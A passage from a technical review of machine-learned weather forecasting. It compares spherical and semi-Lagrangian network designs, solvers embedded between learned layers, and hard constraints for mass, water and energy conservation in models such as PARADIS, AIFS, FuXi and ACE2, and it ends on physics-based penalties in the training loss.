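The degree $\ell$ is the wavenumber of those spectra, and a quarter-degree grid supports degrees up to about 720. A spherical Fourier neural operator (SFNO) calculates the coefficients $a_\ell^m$, multiplies them by learned weights and converts the result back into a map. In the simplest version, all the coefficients of one degree share a weight:

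$$b_\ell^m = w_\ell\, a_\ell^m$$

Rotating the weather map on the globe mixes the coefficients within each degree but not between degrees. Because the layer uses the same weight throughout a degree, rotating the map before applying the layer gives the same result as rotating it afterward, a property called rotational equivariance. One such layer also connects every point on Earth with every other. NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 combines harmonic layers with local ones.

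The symmetry reduces the amount of training data the network needs, because what it learns from lows over the Pacific also applies to lows over the Atlantic. It doesn't need separate weights for each ocean.

But the real Earth is not the same everywhere. A low at 45°N owes its circulation to the Coriolis force, which vanishes at the equator. Mountains and coasts break the symmetry even along a line of latitude. A storm over the open Pacific should develop differently from an identical storm over the Rockies, but a strictly symmetric network that receives only the weather must forecast the same development for both. Designers avoid this problem by supplying terrain height, a land–sea map and latitude as extra inputs. The symmetry then requires only that rotating the weather, the terrain and the Earth's axis together rotates the forecast in the same way, which is also true of the real physical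 laws.

PARADIS takes those inputs and also learns fixed maps of location-specific corrections. A separate correction for every hidden value at every point would require 266 million numbers per layer. Pereira and colleagues instead build the maps from products of latitude profiles and longitude profiles, which requires about 148,000. Many of the resulting maps follow geography, though some look like noise.

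Spherical structure seems to help less than this reasoning suggests. In the ten-model comparison by Garg and colleagues, SFNO and FourCastNet 3 kept their total kinetic energy steadiest, scoring 0.92 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 means no drift. Aurora, which has no harmonic layers, scored 0.90. On keeping a realistic spectrum to day five, the two harmonic networks scored 0.68 (SFNO) and 0.98 (FourCastNet 3). SFNO was trained on squared error one step at a time, whereas FourCastNet 3 was trained on CRPS over several steps. Spherical structure also does not keep a network stable indefinitely, as the long FourCastNet 3 runs by Wang and colleagues showed.

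Removing a geometric prior can even help. Garg and colleagues cite an experiment in which To and colleagues tested the components of Pangu-Weather, which uses learned adjustments tied to position on the Earth and treats the atmosphere as three-dimensional. Neither feature was crucial, and a simpler two-dimensional version with a better training procedure learned faster and had a lower RMSE.

### Tracing air back to its origin

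A 50 m/s jet stream carries air 1,080 km in six hours. A network that passes information only between adjacent cells needs many layers to cover that distance, and each round of mixing can smear the feature it moves. Numerical modellers have long had another method, the semi-Lagrangian scheme, which works backwards from the destination. For a grid point $\mathbf{x}$ with wind $\mathbf{u}$, it finds the departure point of the air that will arrive there,

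$$\mathbf{x}_d=\mathbf{x}-\Delta t\,\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x})$$

and copies the value found at $\mathbf{x}_d$ to $\mathbf{x}$.

Suppose the wind blows from the west at 20 m/s on a grid with 50 km spacing. In six hours the air travels 432 km, so the departure point lies 8.64 cells to the west, between the eighth and ninth grid points. If the temperature is 10°C at the eighth and 12°C at the ninth, interpolation gives

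$$0.36\times10+0.64\times12=11.3\,^\circ\text{C}$$

and this becomes the new temperature at the destination, before any heating or mixing. A journey of 80 cells would take the same two look-ups. Many other grid-based solvers become unstable if air crosses more than about one cell per step; a semi-Lagrangian scheme has no such limit.

Near the poles, the subtraction has to follow the curve of the Earth. For air arriving at 89°N, treating the globe as a flat map would trace the same 432 km journey back along one line of latitude, 223° around the pole. The straight path over the globe starts at 86°N, about 76° of longitude away. PARADIS finds the correct starting point by calculating each path in coordinates centred on the arrival point.

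The network does not apply the method to temperature or humidity directly. It first converts two successive states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, into 1,024 hidden values at each point of a half-degree grid. Eight layers then update these values, which Pereira and colleagues write as $\mathbf{h}$. Each layer has three stages:

$$\mathbf{h}^{*}=\mathbf{h}+\boldsymbol{\alpha}\,[\mathcal{A}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{u})-\mathbf{h}]$$
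$$\mathbf{h}^{**}=\mathbf{h}^{*}+\mathcal{D}(\mathbf{h}^{*})$$
$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{next}}=\mathbf{h}^{**}+\mathcal{R}(\mathbf{h}^{**})$$

In the first stage, a small network estimates the velocities $\mathbf{u}$ from the hidden values. The layer compresses the 1,024 values to 768, traces each one back along its path, interpolates from a patch of 4 by 4 grid points and expands the result again. The learned weights $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$, between 0 and 1, set how much of the transported version to use. The second stage mixes each point with its immediate neighbours. The third stage brings in terrain and works on each vertical column separately. After the last layer, the network interpolates back to the quarter-degree grid, adds back the fine detail it set aside at the start and converts the result into weather variables.

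This structure lets a feature move a long way in one layer without passing through every cell between. The feature may not move with the wind, however, because training sets both the velocities and the quantities they carry. Total mass can also change, because two destinations may copy the contents of the same departure point while another point's contents are not copied at all.

The learned velocities look physically realistic. The fastest waves that matter for weather travel at about 50 m/s relative to the air, so the forecast for a point should depend on conditions within a circle about 1,080 km in radius, shifted upwind. For one location and date, the departure points in PARADIS roughly filled that circle, with some outliers. Averaged over all layers, the learned speeds also resembled maps of real wind speed. Pereira and colleagues present these as examples and do not report a score for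 how well they match.

### Taking the transport away

The clearest demonstration is an artificial test in which Pereira and colleagues trained networks to move a smooth blob a fixed distance around the globe, with a new network for each distance. Their semi-Lagrangian layer has 20 adjustable parameters, while the standard image networks they compared it with, called U-Nets, had about 45,000. A deep U-Net could handle a rotation of 42° but struggled at 68°, which was farther than its filters could reach. The semi-Lagrangian layer got worse only gradually as the distance increased. However, the layer was designed to move a blob without changing it, and in real weather, systems also grow and decay, and water vapour condenses.

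In forecasts for 2020, PARADIS predicted the height of the 500 hPa surface more accurately than the other models compared, up to five days ahead. Its error was 6% lower than GraphCast's at one day, 1% lower at five days and 2% higher at ten. GraphCast was better throughout at predicting temperature at 850 hPa and humidity at 700 hPa. PARADIS kept more small-scale variation than GraphCast, and the extra detail matched ERA5 better. Across 91 tropical storms, its track errors were among the lowest, but ECMWF's HRES predicted storm intensity much better.

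PARADIS and GraphCast differ in both training and structure. To separate the effects of these differences, Pereira and colleagues retrained PARADIS on a 1° grid without one of its three stages, leaving the rest of the setup unchanged.

| Version | Parameters (millions) | Effect on forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 61.5 | – |
| No transport | 40.1 | Large increase for every variable |
| No local mixing | 52.2 | Little change |
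| No column stage | 32.4 | Modest increase for several variables |

Size cannot explain the result, because the smallest version, which lacks the column stage, still forecasts well. By day three, the version without transport also had a badly distorted spectrum.

The cut-down network may also have failed because it had no long-range connection of any kind, and this explanation is harder to exclude. Without transport, information moves horizontally only through the mixing stage, which reaches one cell per layer. With eight layers on a 1° grid, information can travel roughly 900 km from north to south per six-hour forecast step, and half as far from east to west at 60° latitude. Fast-moving weather travels further than that. The experiment shows that PARADIS needs its transport stage, but a fair comparison would replace that stage with long mesh edges or global attention, which compares all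 points with each other, and keep the rest of the network the same.

PARADIS does not appear to have entered operations. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a public notice that it has replaced Canada's nudging method, though *From Past to Future* (Corbeil, Fortier and colleagues, 2025) described it in September 2025 as on track to do so by the end of 2026. Those slides also expected the nudged system to enter operations that winter, but it did so only on 26 May 2026 (Meteorological Service of Canada, 2026). *Bridging Physics and Machine Learning to Enhance Weather Forecasting at ECCC* (Diaconescu, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes GEML, the learned model that steers the nudged system, as based on GraphCast. It presents PARADIS as a separate model and gives no date for its use.

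### Solving equations between learned layers

PARADIS borrows a numerical method and leaves the equations to training. Other networks contain explicit equations. ClimODE, according to Pereira and colleagues, treats the weather as continuous transport governed by a neural differential equation, meaning that a network supplies part of a rate of change and a standard solver adds it up over time. The underlying physical rule is a continuity equation,

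$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial t}+\nabla\cdot(q\,\mathbf{u})=0$$

which says that the amount of $q$ in a region changes only by what flows across its edges, so an exact solution conserves the total. The velocity $\mathbf{u}$ still has to come from learning, and the guarantee does not extend to sources, sinks or corrections that a network adds afterwards. Pereira and colleagues say that the computing cost of such models has so far kept them from competing with the best learned forecasters at quarter-degree resolution.

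WeatherGFT alternates learned blocks with a solver for the equations of air motion, heat and moisture. Its 24 modules run in sequence, each covering 15 minutes, for a total of six hours. According to *Physics-Constrained Neural Networks for Improved Short-Term Weather Forecasting* (Bugaev, Buzaev and colleagues, 2026), each module adds 0.1 times the output of its physics branch to 0.9 times the output of its network branch and passes the sum to the solver. The solver obeys its equations within each short step, but most of its starting state comes from the network, so the forecast as a whole does not solve a fixed set of equations.

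Bugaev and colleagues let training choose the mixture. The learned weights averaged close to one half, and accuracy did not improve. Fixing the physics weight at higher values made forecasts worse. Training also gave the physics less weight near the edges of the map, where the solver lacks neighbouring values.

The developers had trained the chain of modules only on forecasts for one, three and six hours ahead, and it also did badly at the hours between.

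### A test over the South Pacific

Bugaev and colleagues then tested whether a solver of this kind improves other networks. Their region runs from just north of the equator to 39°S and from 174°E to 96°W, and the grid spacing is about 1.4°. They trained on hourly data from 2000 to 2003 and tested on 2004.

They first improved WeatherGFT's solver. A new way of calculating gradients reduced false ripples near sharp fronts, the Coriolis term now varied with latitude, and a small added viscosity damped grid-scale noise. Together, these changes allowed time steps of 20 minutes instead of five and cut the mean squared error of one-day forecasts by up to 26%, equivalent to about 14% in RMSE. Some of the original model's error had therefore come from how it solved the equations.

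They also added the solver to two networks designed for predicting video. PredFormer takes in 12 hours of weather and predicts the next 12 at once. The solver corrects each forecast hour separately and does not pass the correction on to the next hour. IAM4VP forecasts one hour at a time, using past observations and its own earlier output. The solver runs inside this loop, taking three 20-minute steps for each forecast hour.

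The table gives the average error across variables, as a percentage above the best model at each lead time.

| Model | 1 h | 3 h | 6 h | 12 h | 24 h | 60 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredFormer | 60 | 42 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| PredFormer with solver | 50 | 42 | 27 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| IAM4VP | 0 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| IAM4VP with solver | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| WeatherGFT | 20 | 17 | 13 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
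| WeatherGFT, one reused block | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| PredRNN (no solver) | 70 | 58 | 47 | 25 | 19 | 10 |
| SimVP (no solver) | 140 | 108 | 67 | 30 | 15 | 5 |

A model with a solver was best, or tied for best, up to 12 hours, and PredFormer without one was best at 24 and 60 hours. The solver reduced IAM4VP's average error by 5–7% between three and 12 hours and did not change it after that. It improved PredFormer only at one hour and made it worse from six hours on. The solver therefore does not explain why IAM4VP lost its lead at 24 hours, when PredFormer, which has nine times as many parameters, overtook both versions of IAM4VP.

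These averages are smaller than the 8–22% gain that Bugaev and colleagues report in their abstract for lead times of one to 12 hours. Most of IAM4VP's improvement came from one variable, the height of the 150 hPa surface, for which the solver cut the error by 40% at three hours and 16% at 12 hours. The gain was about 3% for wind at 500 hPa and at most 1% for humidity near the surface.

Bugaev and colleagues attribute the fading benefit to accumulated error and to simplified equations, which omit important processes below the grid scale. Their solver also leaves out sunlight and heat exchange with the sea. Such omissions matter little at first. An equation that leaves out a cooling of 1.5°C a day is wrong by only 0.06°C after an hour, far below the best model's temperature error of 0.55°C at 150 hPa. After 60 hours, the omission would add up to 3.75°C unless the network corrected it, more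 than twice the best model's error of 1.73°C. The region's open edges also contribute, because the solver receives no data on incoming air, and air moving at 20 m/s travels 4,300 km in 60 hours, nearly the region's north–south extent.

PredFormer's version is also limited because, if the network puts a storm in the wrong place, a solver that steps forward from that state will produce a consistent storm that is still in the wrong place.

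This account is plausible but untested, because Bugaev and colleagues did not add the missing processes to see whether the benefit lasted longer. They also used only four years of training data. A network trained on forty might learn more of the short-range physics by itself and gain less from the solver. They based their claim of better physical realism mainly on example maps, without measuring drift or balance.

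### Does the training recipe matter more?

Garg and colleagues argue that developers have overrated architecture. They divide forecast error into four parts:

$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\text{architecture}}+\varepsilon_{\text{loss}}+\varepsilon_{\text{data}}+\varepsilon_{\text{training}}$$

and claim that the first is much smaller than the rest at current resolutions. Their mathematical case concerns how well a network can represent a field of a given smoothness $s$. Harmonics up to degree $L$ leave an error of at most a constant times $L^{-s}$. A mesh of $N$ points leaves one of at most a constant times $N^{-s/2}$, plus a term for the limits of the particular design. Since $N$ points can support harmonics up to a degree of about $\sqrt{N}$, the two errors shrink at the same rate. With a million points and the smoothness they assign to 500 hPa heights, $s=1.5$, the factor is about 0.00003.

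This calculation is not enough to support the conclusion. It measures how accurately a network can store one weather map, whereas forecasting requires learning the rule that turns today's map into tomorrow's. The extra term for meshes also includes limited reach, which a transport layer is meant to fix. A good prior helps mostly by ruling out wrong answers, so the network can find a right one from a limited archive. In the four-part sum, this benefit would appear as smaller errors from data and training, and would not be attributed to the architecture.

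Their ten-model comparison offers more direct evidence. AIFS, FengWu and FuXi, which all have different architectures, took the top three places at most lead times. The ten models also tended to make the same errors. The error pattern common to all of them made up about half of the total error at day one and 62% at day eight, compared with the roughly 10% expected if their errors had been unrelated. But shared errors can come from the chaotic atmosphere or from shared training data, and they are little help in explaining the rest of the error. The models also differed in accuracy, with errors in 500 hPa height ranging from 24 to 39 m at day five.

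Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot isolate the effect of architecture because each model had its own loss, data and training. They still found signs of its influence at wavelengths below about 800 km, where models of the same family make more similar errors than models of different families.

The strongest evidence for changing the training loss is a controlled experiment by Subich and colleagues, who changed only GraphCast's loss and improved its effective resolution from 1,250 to 160 km. No architectural change discussed here has sharpened forecasts as much. A controlled comparison with PARADIS supports changing the architecture. In the same 1° setup, replacing its usual loss with squared error made little difference to most upper-air variables at short range, while removing transport from the network quickly raised the error for every variable.

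The two results are compatible if architecture matters only up to a threshold. Garg and colleagues quote the developers of another model, FastNet, who found architecture secondary "beyond certain minimum requirements". One such requirement is probably carrying information far enough in one forecast step, and PARADIS without transport may fail to meet it. Long mesh edges, harmonic layers and attention all meet it in other ways, which would explain why such different networks score so similarly. No one has tested whether tracing air back to its origin works better than these alternatives when the data, loss and training are the same.

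## Enforcing conservation laws and physical limits on the output

A final layer that corrects the network's output at every step can keep a forecast's totals right, which spherical structure and transport layers cannot do. *Physical Constraints in ML Weather Forecasting*, a commentary, describes a 2021 comparison by Tom Beucler and others that tested this idea on networks replacing parameterisations in climate models. Final layers that enforced the conservation laws made them hold exactly with no loss of skill, whereas penalties in the training loss made them hold only approximately. Those networks ran inside a physics model, but a learned forecaster has to conserve totals for the whole globe over dozens of steps without a surrounding solver.

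### Limits on single values

The simplest hard constraints keep a value within its possible range. An early version of ECMWF's AIFS often predicted negative rainfall. It also sometimes predicted more rain from convection than rain in total. Forecasters can set negative values to zero afterwards. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, instead put the limits into the network's last layer, so that they also act during training. They used two functions:

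$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x),\qquad \mathrm{HardTanh}(x)=\min(1,\max(0,x))$$

ReLU applies to rainfall, humidity, runoff and sunlight at the ground, which cannot be negative. HardTanh applies to cloud cover and soil moisture, which run from 0 to 1. For convective rain, the network predicts a fraction, and the layer multiplies it by the total:

$$P_{\text{conv}}=\mathrm{HardTanh}(c)\times P_{\text{total}}$$

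If the total is 5 mm and the raw fraction $c$ is 1.2, the layer gives 5 mm of convective rain instead of 6 mm. The layer handles snowfall the same way, and also low, medium and high cloud, which it treats as fractions of total cloud.

The limit on rainfall also made the forecasts more accurate. Most places are dry most of the time, and a network without the limit tends to predict a trace of rain in dry places because it is difficult to output exactly zero. ReLU sets every negative output to zero, so any negative value counts as dry. Moldovan and colleagues looked at the values before the final layer and found large negative numbers over the Sahara that rose smoothly towards zero near areas of rain. Through training, the negative values had become a rough measure of how far each place was from raining.

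The new AIFS gained about a day of lead time in its rainfall scores, but it also had more training data and a new training schedule. To isolate the effect of the limit, Moldovan and colleagues retrained the new model without it. For June to August 2023, the rainfall scores fell to about the old version's level, so the limit accounts for most of the gain. The limit did little for heavy rain, and the new AIFS still predicted too few events above 10 mm, probably because it was trained on squared error and has a coarse grid.

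ReLU can also hinder training. If the network gives a negative value where rain fell, a small change to that value leaves the output at zero, so training cannot use the error to adjust the weights. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes a remedy for variables such as sea ice, which is zero over most of the ocean. During training, the layer multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so they still affect the weights. The layer applies the strict limits again when the model makes a forecast.

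### Four corrections in sequence

None of these limits conserves mass or energy. In *Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes*, Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) took a version of FuXi with a 1° grid and 13 pressure levels and added layers that conserve both. The layers make four corrections after each six-hour step, in training and in use.

The first sets negative humidity and rainfall to zero.

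The second keeps the mass of dry air at its starting value, $M_d(0)$, by adjusting the water in the air. Let $q$ be the fraction of each kilogram of air that is water vapour, cloud droplets or rain. Then $1-q$ is the dry fraction, and the layer rescales it:

$$q^{*}=1-(1-q)\,\frac{M_d(0)}{M_d(t)}$$

The correction removes almost the same amount of water from every kilogram of air, humid or dry. For an error of $10^{14}$ kg, which is typical for FuXi, it removes about 0.02 g per kilogram, more than the air at 150 hPa usually holds. Sha and colleagues found that correcting the upper levels threatened the stability of training, so they apply the correction only below the 600 hPa level. For the same error, it then removes about 0.05 g per kilogram, while humid air near the ground holds 10 g or more.

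The third correction closes the water budget. Over six hours, global rainfall has to equal global evaporation $\overline{E}$ minus any gain in the water stored in the air, $\Delta\overline{W}$. The layer multiplies the rainfall $P$ in every cell by whatever factor makes this true:

$$P^{*}=P\;\frac{\overline{E}-\Delta\overline{W}}{\overline{P}}$$

Suppose that, in units of $10^{14}$ kg per six hours, evaporation is 3.5, the air gains 0.1 of water and the network's raw rainfall is 3.74. Rainfall should be $3.5-0.1=3.4$, so the rainfall in every cell is multiplied by $3.4/3.74=0.91$. A cell with 50 mm of rain then gets 45 mm, and a cell with 1 mm gets 0.9 mm.

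The fourth closes the energy budget. The total energy $\mathcal{E}$, the same sum as in the test for energy drift, should change only by the net energy $F$ that enters through the top of the atmosphere and the surface. The layer compares the total that this implies with the network's total and puts the whole difference into temperature:

$$\gamma=\frac{\mathcal{E}(t-\Delta t)+F\,\Delta t}{\mathcal{E}(t)},\qquad T^{*}=\gamma T+\frac{\gamma-1}{c_p}\left(L_vq+\Phi_s+\tfrac12|\mathbf{u}|^2\right)$$

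The correction is applied to temperature because thermal energy is by far the largest part of the total energy. Early in training, when errors are large, even removing all the latent heat might not balance the energy budget. In a trained network the correction is small. An imbalance of 20 watts per square metre over six hours requires a temperature change of about 0.04°C.

The order matters because some corrections change the inputs of others. Setting negative humidity to zero adds water to the air, so doing it last would change totals that were already correct. The second correction changes $q$, which is used to calculate the stored water in the third and the latent heat in the fourth. Sha and colleagues say all four have to run in the order given. But their formulas would allow the last two to be swapped, since rainfall does not appear in the energy budget and temperature does not appear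 in the water budget.

By keeping dry air constant, the second correction also keeps the atmosphere's water at its starting value. Sha and colleagues add up the air between 1 and 1000 hPa everywhere, whatever the actual surface pressure. This fixes the total mass of air in the calculation, so the dry part can change only if the water changes by the opposite amount. In the example, the second correction would remove the gain of 0.1 before the third is applied, and the factor would be $3.5/3.74=0.94$. Holding water constant is a fair approximation over ten days and rules out drifts like the 2–3% that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather showed, but it would be wrong over a season because the amount of water in the real atmosphere varies through the year.

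### FuXi with and without the corrections

Sha and colleagues trained two versions of FuXi on ERA5 from 1979 to 2018, one with all four corrections and one with none, and tested them on 2020 and 2021. The table gives the typical size of the imbalance in each global budget.

| Budget | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Dry air | about $10^{14}$ kg | 80–95% smaller |
| Water | about $10^{9}$ kg/s | $10^{1}$ to $10^{3}$ kg/s |
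| Energy | about $10^{16}$ W | about $10^{9}$ W |

Sha and colleagues give the water figures in kilograms, but only kilograms per second fits the size of global rainfall. Without corrections, the energy imbalance is about 20 watts per square metre, and the corrections remove nearly all of it. Conservation of dry air improves least because its error is a tiny difference between two huge totals, and the computer carries only about seven significant digits. Even without corrections, the imbalances stayed near those in ERA5 for 15 days.

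The corrections improved rainfall forecasts most. Sha and colleagues scored these with SEEPS, a measure that sorts each day into dry, light or heavy rain by local standards and penalises forecasts in the wrong category. Uncorrected FuXi was about 20% worse than ECMWF's physics-based HRES on the first two days. The corrected version was only slightly worse than HRES up to day three and 5–7% better later on. It scored better because it mostly avoided the false light rain that the uncorrected version produced over the Sahara, the coast of West Africa and the South Pole, where hardly any rain falls.

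Sha and colleagues attribute the improvement to training. In the worked example, the excess rainfall of 0.34 equals a drizzle of only 0.07 mm per six hours over the whole globe. The third correction scales down all rain, so a storm that the network had correctly forecast at 50 mm is reduced to 45 mm. Squared error penalises the missing 5 mm heavily, so training lowers the loss by removing the drizzle. On this account, the scaling factor has most of its effect during training and should be close to 1 by the time the model makes forecasts.

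The experiment cannot confirm this, because the uncorrected FuXi also lacked the first correction. In AIFS, a limit at zero was enough to reduce false drizzle without a water budget. *Physical Constraints in ML Weather Forecasting* raises the question of how much of the gain from conservation would remain once such limits are in place. Sha and colleagues could have answered this question by training a third FuXi with only the first of the four corrections, but they did not.

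The corrected version was also more accurate for pressure, temperature, wind and the height of the 500 hPa surface from about day four, and the difference grew with time. A slow drift in heat and moisture that the corrections prevent would fit this pattern, but nobody has traced the cause. Sha and colleagues conclude that the corrections brought typical gains of 5%, and up to 10% for moisture. However, their results show both versions beating HRES by about these percentages at day ten, so the corrections account for only part of those gains. For heat fluxes and outgoing radiation, which no correction changes directly, the gain over the uncorrected version was 0.3–0.5%. The comparison used only one network of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could explain gains that small.

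Both versions lost fine-scale energy at the same rate, so the corrections did not reduce blur, and the corrected version's lower RMSE did not come from extra blurring. The corrections also require retraining, ideally from scratch, and made the first stage of training about a fifth slower.

### Levels that follow the ground

Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the contribution of terrain-following coordinates and conservation schemes*, replaced FuXi's pressure levels with levels that follow the terrain near the ground and flatten out higher up. The pressure at each level is $p=\alpha+\beta p_s$, where $p_s$ is the surface pressure and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed numbers. The dry-air correction now changes surface pressure instead of water:

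$$p_s^{*}=p_s\,\frac{M_d(0)-M_\alpha}{M_\beta}$$

Here $M_\alpha$ is the part of the dry air mass that does not depend on surface pressure, and $M_\beta$ is the part proportional to surface pressure. This version conserves the actual mass of dry air and lets the water vary.

The follow-up also checked rain against a NASA satellite record instead of ERA5, which contains too much drizzle. With terrain-following levels, the corrections improved forecasts of whether at least 0.1 mm would fall in a day, but made almost no difference for falls above 25 mm. Forecasts of heavy rain improved because of the new levels. On 1 February 2020, a band of very moist air from the Pacific brought extreme rain to the coast around Vancouver. Five days ahead, the pressure-level version forecast about 15 mm too little on the windward slopes, while both terrain-following versions came close to the satellite figures.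 Pressure levels near the ground pass through mountains, where the data contain invented values, and Sha and colleagues suspect that these values weakened the forecast wind blowing onto the slopes.

The terrain-following levels made forecasts of the 500 hPa height worse, because the shape of the ground now affected fields far above it. The comparison between the two kinds of level is also imperfect, since the terrain-following versions had 18 levels and the other had 13. The limit at zero was again applied together with the conservation corrections, so their effects on drizzle still cannot be separated.

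### Corrections in long climate runs

A drift too small to matter in a ten-day forecast can spoil a century-long simulation. According to Beucler and colleagues, this is why ACE2, a network that imitates a global atmosphere model, has hard constraints that conserve dry air and water. Its predecessor, ACE, had neither constraint. *ACE* (2023) reports that the global water budget was usually wrong by less than 0.1 mm a day but at times by 0.4 mm, compared with global rainfall of about 3 mm a day. Dry-air pressure deviated by up to 1.5 hPa but did not drift steadily over the years.

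ACE2 takes the change in average dry-air pressure since the last step and subtracts it from the surface pressure everywhere:

$$p_s^{*}(t)=p_s(t)-\left\langle p_{\text{dry}}(t)-p_{\text{dry}}(t-\Delta t)\right\rangle$$

According to *ACE2* (2024), a version trained without conservation strayed by up to 0.2 hPa. The corrected model still drifted slightly in some runs, by less than 0.02 hPa in ten years, possibly because of rounding. Its correction compares each step with the previous one, so rounding errors can add up over the 14,600 steps in a decade. FuXi and *CAMulator* (2025), another climate emulator, avoid this problem by always comparing with the starting value.

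ACE2 also removes negative values and closes the water budget, both globally and in each column of air. A later version also conserves energy, a correction added after an ACE2 model clearly failed to do so when the carbon dioxide in the air suddenly quadrupled. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) describes the correction as adding the same number of degrees everywhere, whereas FuXi scales temperatures, which changes air at 300 K about one and a half times as much as air at 200 K. The ACE2 developers switched on the energy correction only late in training, once the network predicted the terms of the budget well. FuXi was occasionally unstable when its corrections were active from the first few rounds of training.

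A corrector that runs throughout training can change what the network learns. In *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of ACE2 further, some with the corrector and some without, then ran both kinds with the corrector switched off. After one day, the networks trained with the corrector had 60% higher error in rainfall and 94% higher error in 500 hPa height than those trained without it. By day three, the gap in rainfall error had shrunk to 7%. At 10 and 30 days, the networks trained with the corrector had rainfall errors 13–16% lower, although their temperature and height errors at 10 days were still about 10% higher. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the gap would grow. This part of the study used only three training runs per version.

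The raw output matters to developers who want to know whether the network has learned the physics, but hardly to forecasters who always leave the corrector on. Adding a small training penalty on the error in the raw rainfall turned a deficit of 4.9% at three days into a lead of 4.4%. It also made the corrected one-day rainfall forecasts 0.7% more accurate.

Training each version nine times made the accuracy comparison more reliable. The table shows how much lower the error was with the corrector used in both training and forecasting than with no corrector at all.

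| Variable | One day | Three days |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature near the ground | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 500 hPa height | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Rainfall | 2.6% | 0.0% |

Over ten days, the corrector raised rainfall errors by 2.5%. The corrector's gains are small and may be overstated, because the released ACE2 had trained with it from the start and the copies without it had to learn to conserve air late in training. In a smaller test, dry-air pressure in such copies strayed by up to 13 hPa on average, compared with 0.2 hPa in the ACE2 version that never had a conservation step, though the two tests used different data.

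### What a correct total leaves open

If all the excess rain in the worked example fell over the Sahara, scaling rainfall by a single global factor would cut the rain from a storm in Norway by 9% and leave 91% of the false rain in the Sahara. Training can reduce such errors, as the drizzle argument suggests, but only for the kinds of weather in the training archive.

Zhang and colleagues tried applying ACE2's corrections at the wrong longitudes. One-day forecasts of 500 hPa height were 4.8% better with correctly placed corrections than with none, but only 0.9% better than with the shifted ones. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on location, probably because the dry-air correction is the same everywhere. For rainfall, the shifted corrections were worse than none.

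Closing a budget also does not show which term was wrong. In the example, multiplying evaporation by 1.10 would close the water budget as well as multiplying rainfall by 0.91. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) tested both methods in ACE with quadrupled carbon dioxide. Neither gave the right rapid changes in rainfall and evaporation, and scaling evaporation gave a response with the wrong sign. FuXi's network predicts evaporation and the heat it carries off as separate variables, although they are the same process in different units. The water budget uses one and the energy budget uses the other, so both budgets can close even when the two variables are inconsistent.

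ACE2's column budget is stricter because each column's rain, evaporation, storage and moisture inflow from neighbouring columns must balance. A column can still have too much rain if the inflow is too large by the same amount.

The training data pose a different problem because ERA5's own budgets do not close. Even if a network copied ERA5's evaporation and stored water perfectly, the correction would scale its rainfall away from ERA5's, and the training loss would penalize the difference. Sha and colleagues see the corrections as a remedy for this flaw. They also note that the water and energy stored in ERA5 do not drift steadily, whereas those in the uncorrected FuXi do. But a steady amount of stored water does not prove that rain and evaporation match. If ERA5's evaporation is too high, the third correction makes the rainfall too high as well.

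Developers can avoid the conflict by training on output from a physics model that conserves air and water. The comparison of ACE2 with and without conservation used output from one such model, SHiELD. In that comparison, the dry-air correction consistently reduced the average error in surface pressure.

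## Adding physics to the training loss

A final layer can correct a total because a simple formula turns the wrong total into the right one. No such formula exists for much of the physics that learned forecasters get wrong, such as how wind carries heat or how much energy each length scale should hold. A developer can still measure how far a forecast strays from a rule and add that measure to the training loss:

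$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat x_i-x_i)^2+\sum_j\lambda_j\,\frac{1}{M_j}\sum_{m=1}^{M_j}R_j(\hat x;m)^2$$

The first part is the squared error between the forecast $\hat x$ and the ERA5 value $x$. In the second part, the residual $R_j$ is how much the forecast breaks rule $j$ at point $m$, and $\lambda_j$ is the weight of that rule.

The developer has to choose the rule, where to apply it and how much weight to give it. A good rule holds in the ERA5 data on the network's grid, because otherwise the loss penalizes even a perfect forecast. Some rules apply only in certain regions. A penalty for departing from geostrophic balance, for example, has to leave out the tropics, where the formula divides by a Coriolis parameter close to zero. The weight depends on the units as well as the rule's importance, because measuring pressure in pascals instead of hectopascals multiplies a squared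 residual by 10,000.

Developers have built penalties from the equations of physics, the distribution of energy across length scales, and relationships that a second network has learned between variables.

### Penalising broken equations

Equation penalties come from physics-informed neural networks, which were designed to solve equations. Such a network takes a place and a time and returns a value such as temperature. Software can differentiate this function exactly at any points the developer picks, put the derivatives into an equation and penalise any imbalance between its two sides. The trained network describes only one solution, so a new starting state usually means training again. Learned forecasters use the penalty but not this network design. They produce maps a few hours apart, so they have to estimate derivatives from the differences between neighbouring cells and successive maps.

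*PINN-Cast* adds two such terms to the squared error, one for the energy of the wind and one for temperature:

$$L_{\text{kinetic}}=\left|\tfrac12(\hat u^2+\hat v^2)-\tfrac12(u^2+v^2)\right|$$
$$L_{\text{thermo}}=\text{mean}\left[\left(\frac{\Delta \hat T}{\Delta t}+\hat u\frac{\Delta \hat T}{\Delta x}+\hat v\frac{\Delta \hat T}{\Delta y}\right)^2\right]$$

The kinetic term compares the forecast's kinetic energy with ERA5's. If ERA5 has a 20 m/s wind and a blurred forecast has calm air, the difference is 200 joules per kilogram. If the forecast wind is also 20 m/s but from the wrong direction, the difference is zero. The temperature term uses only the forecast, and is zero if the temperature at each place changes only because the wind brings in warmer or colder air. The weights are 0.1 to 0.5 for the kinetic term and 0.8 for the temperature term.

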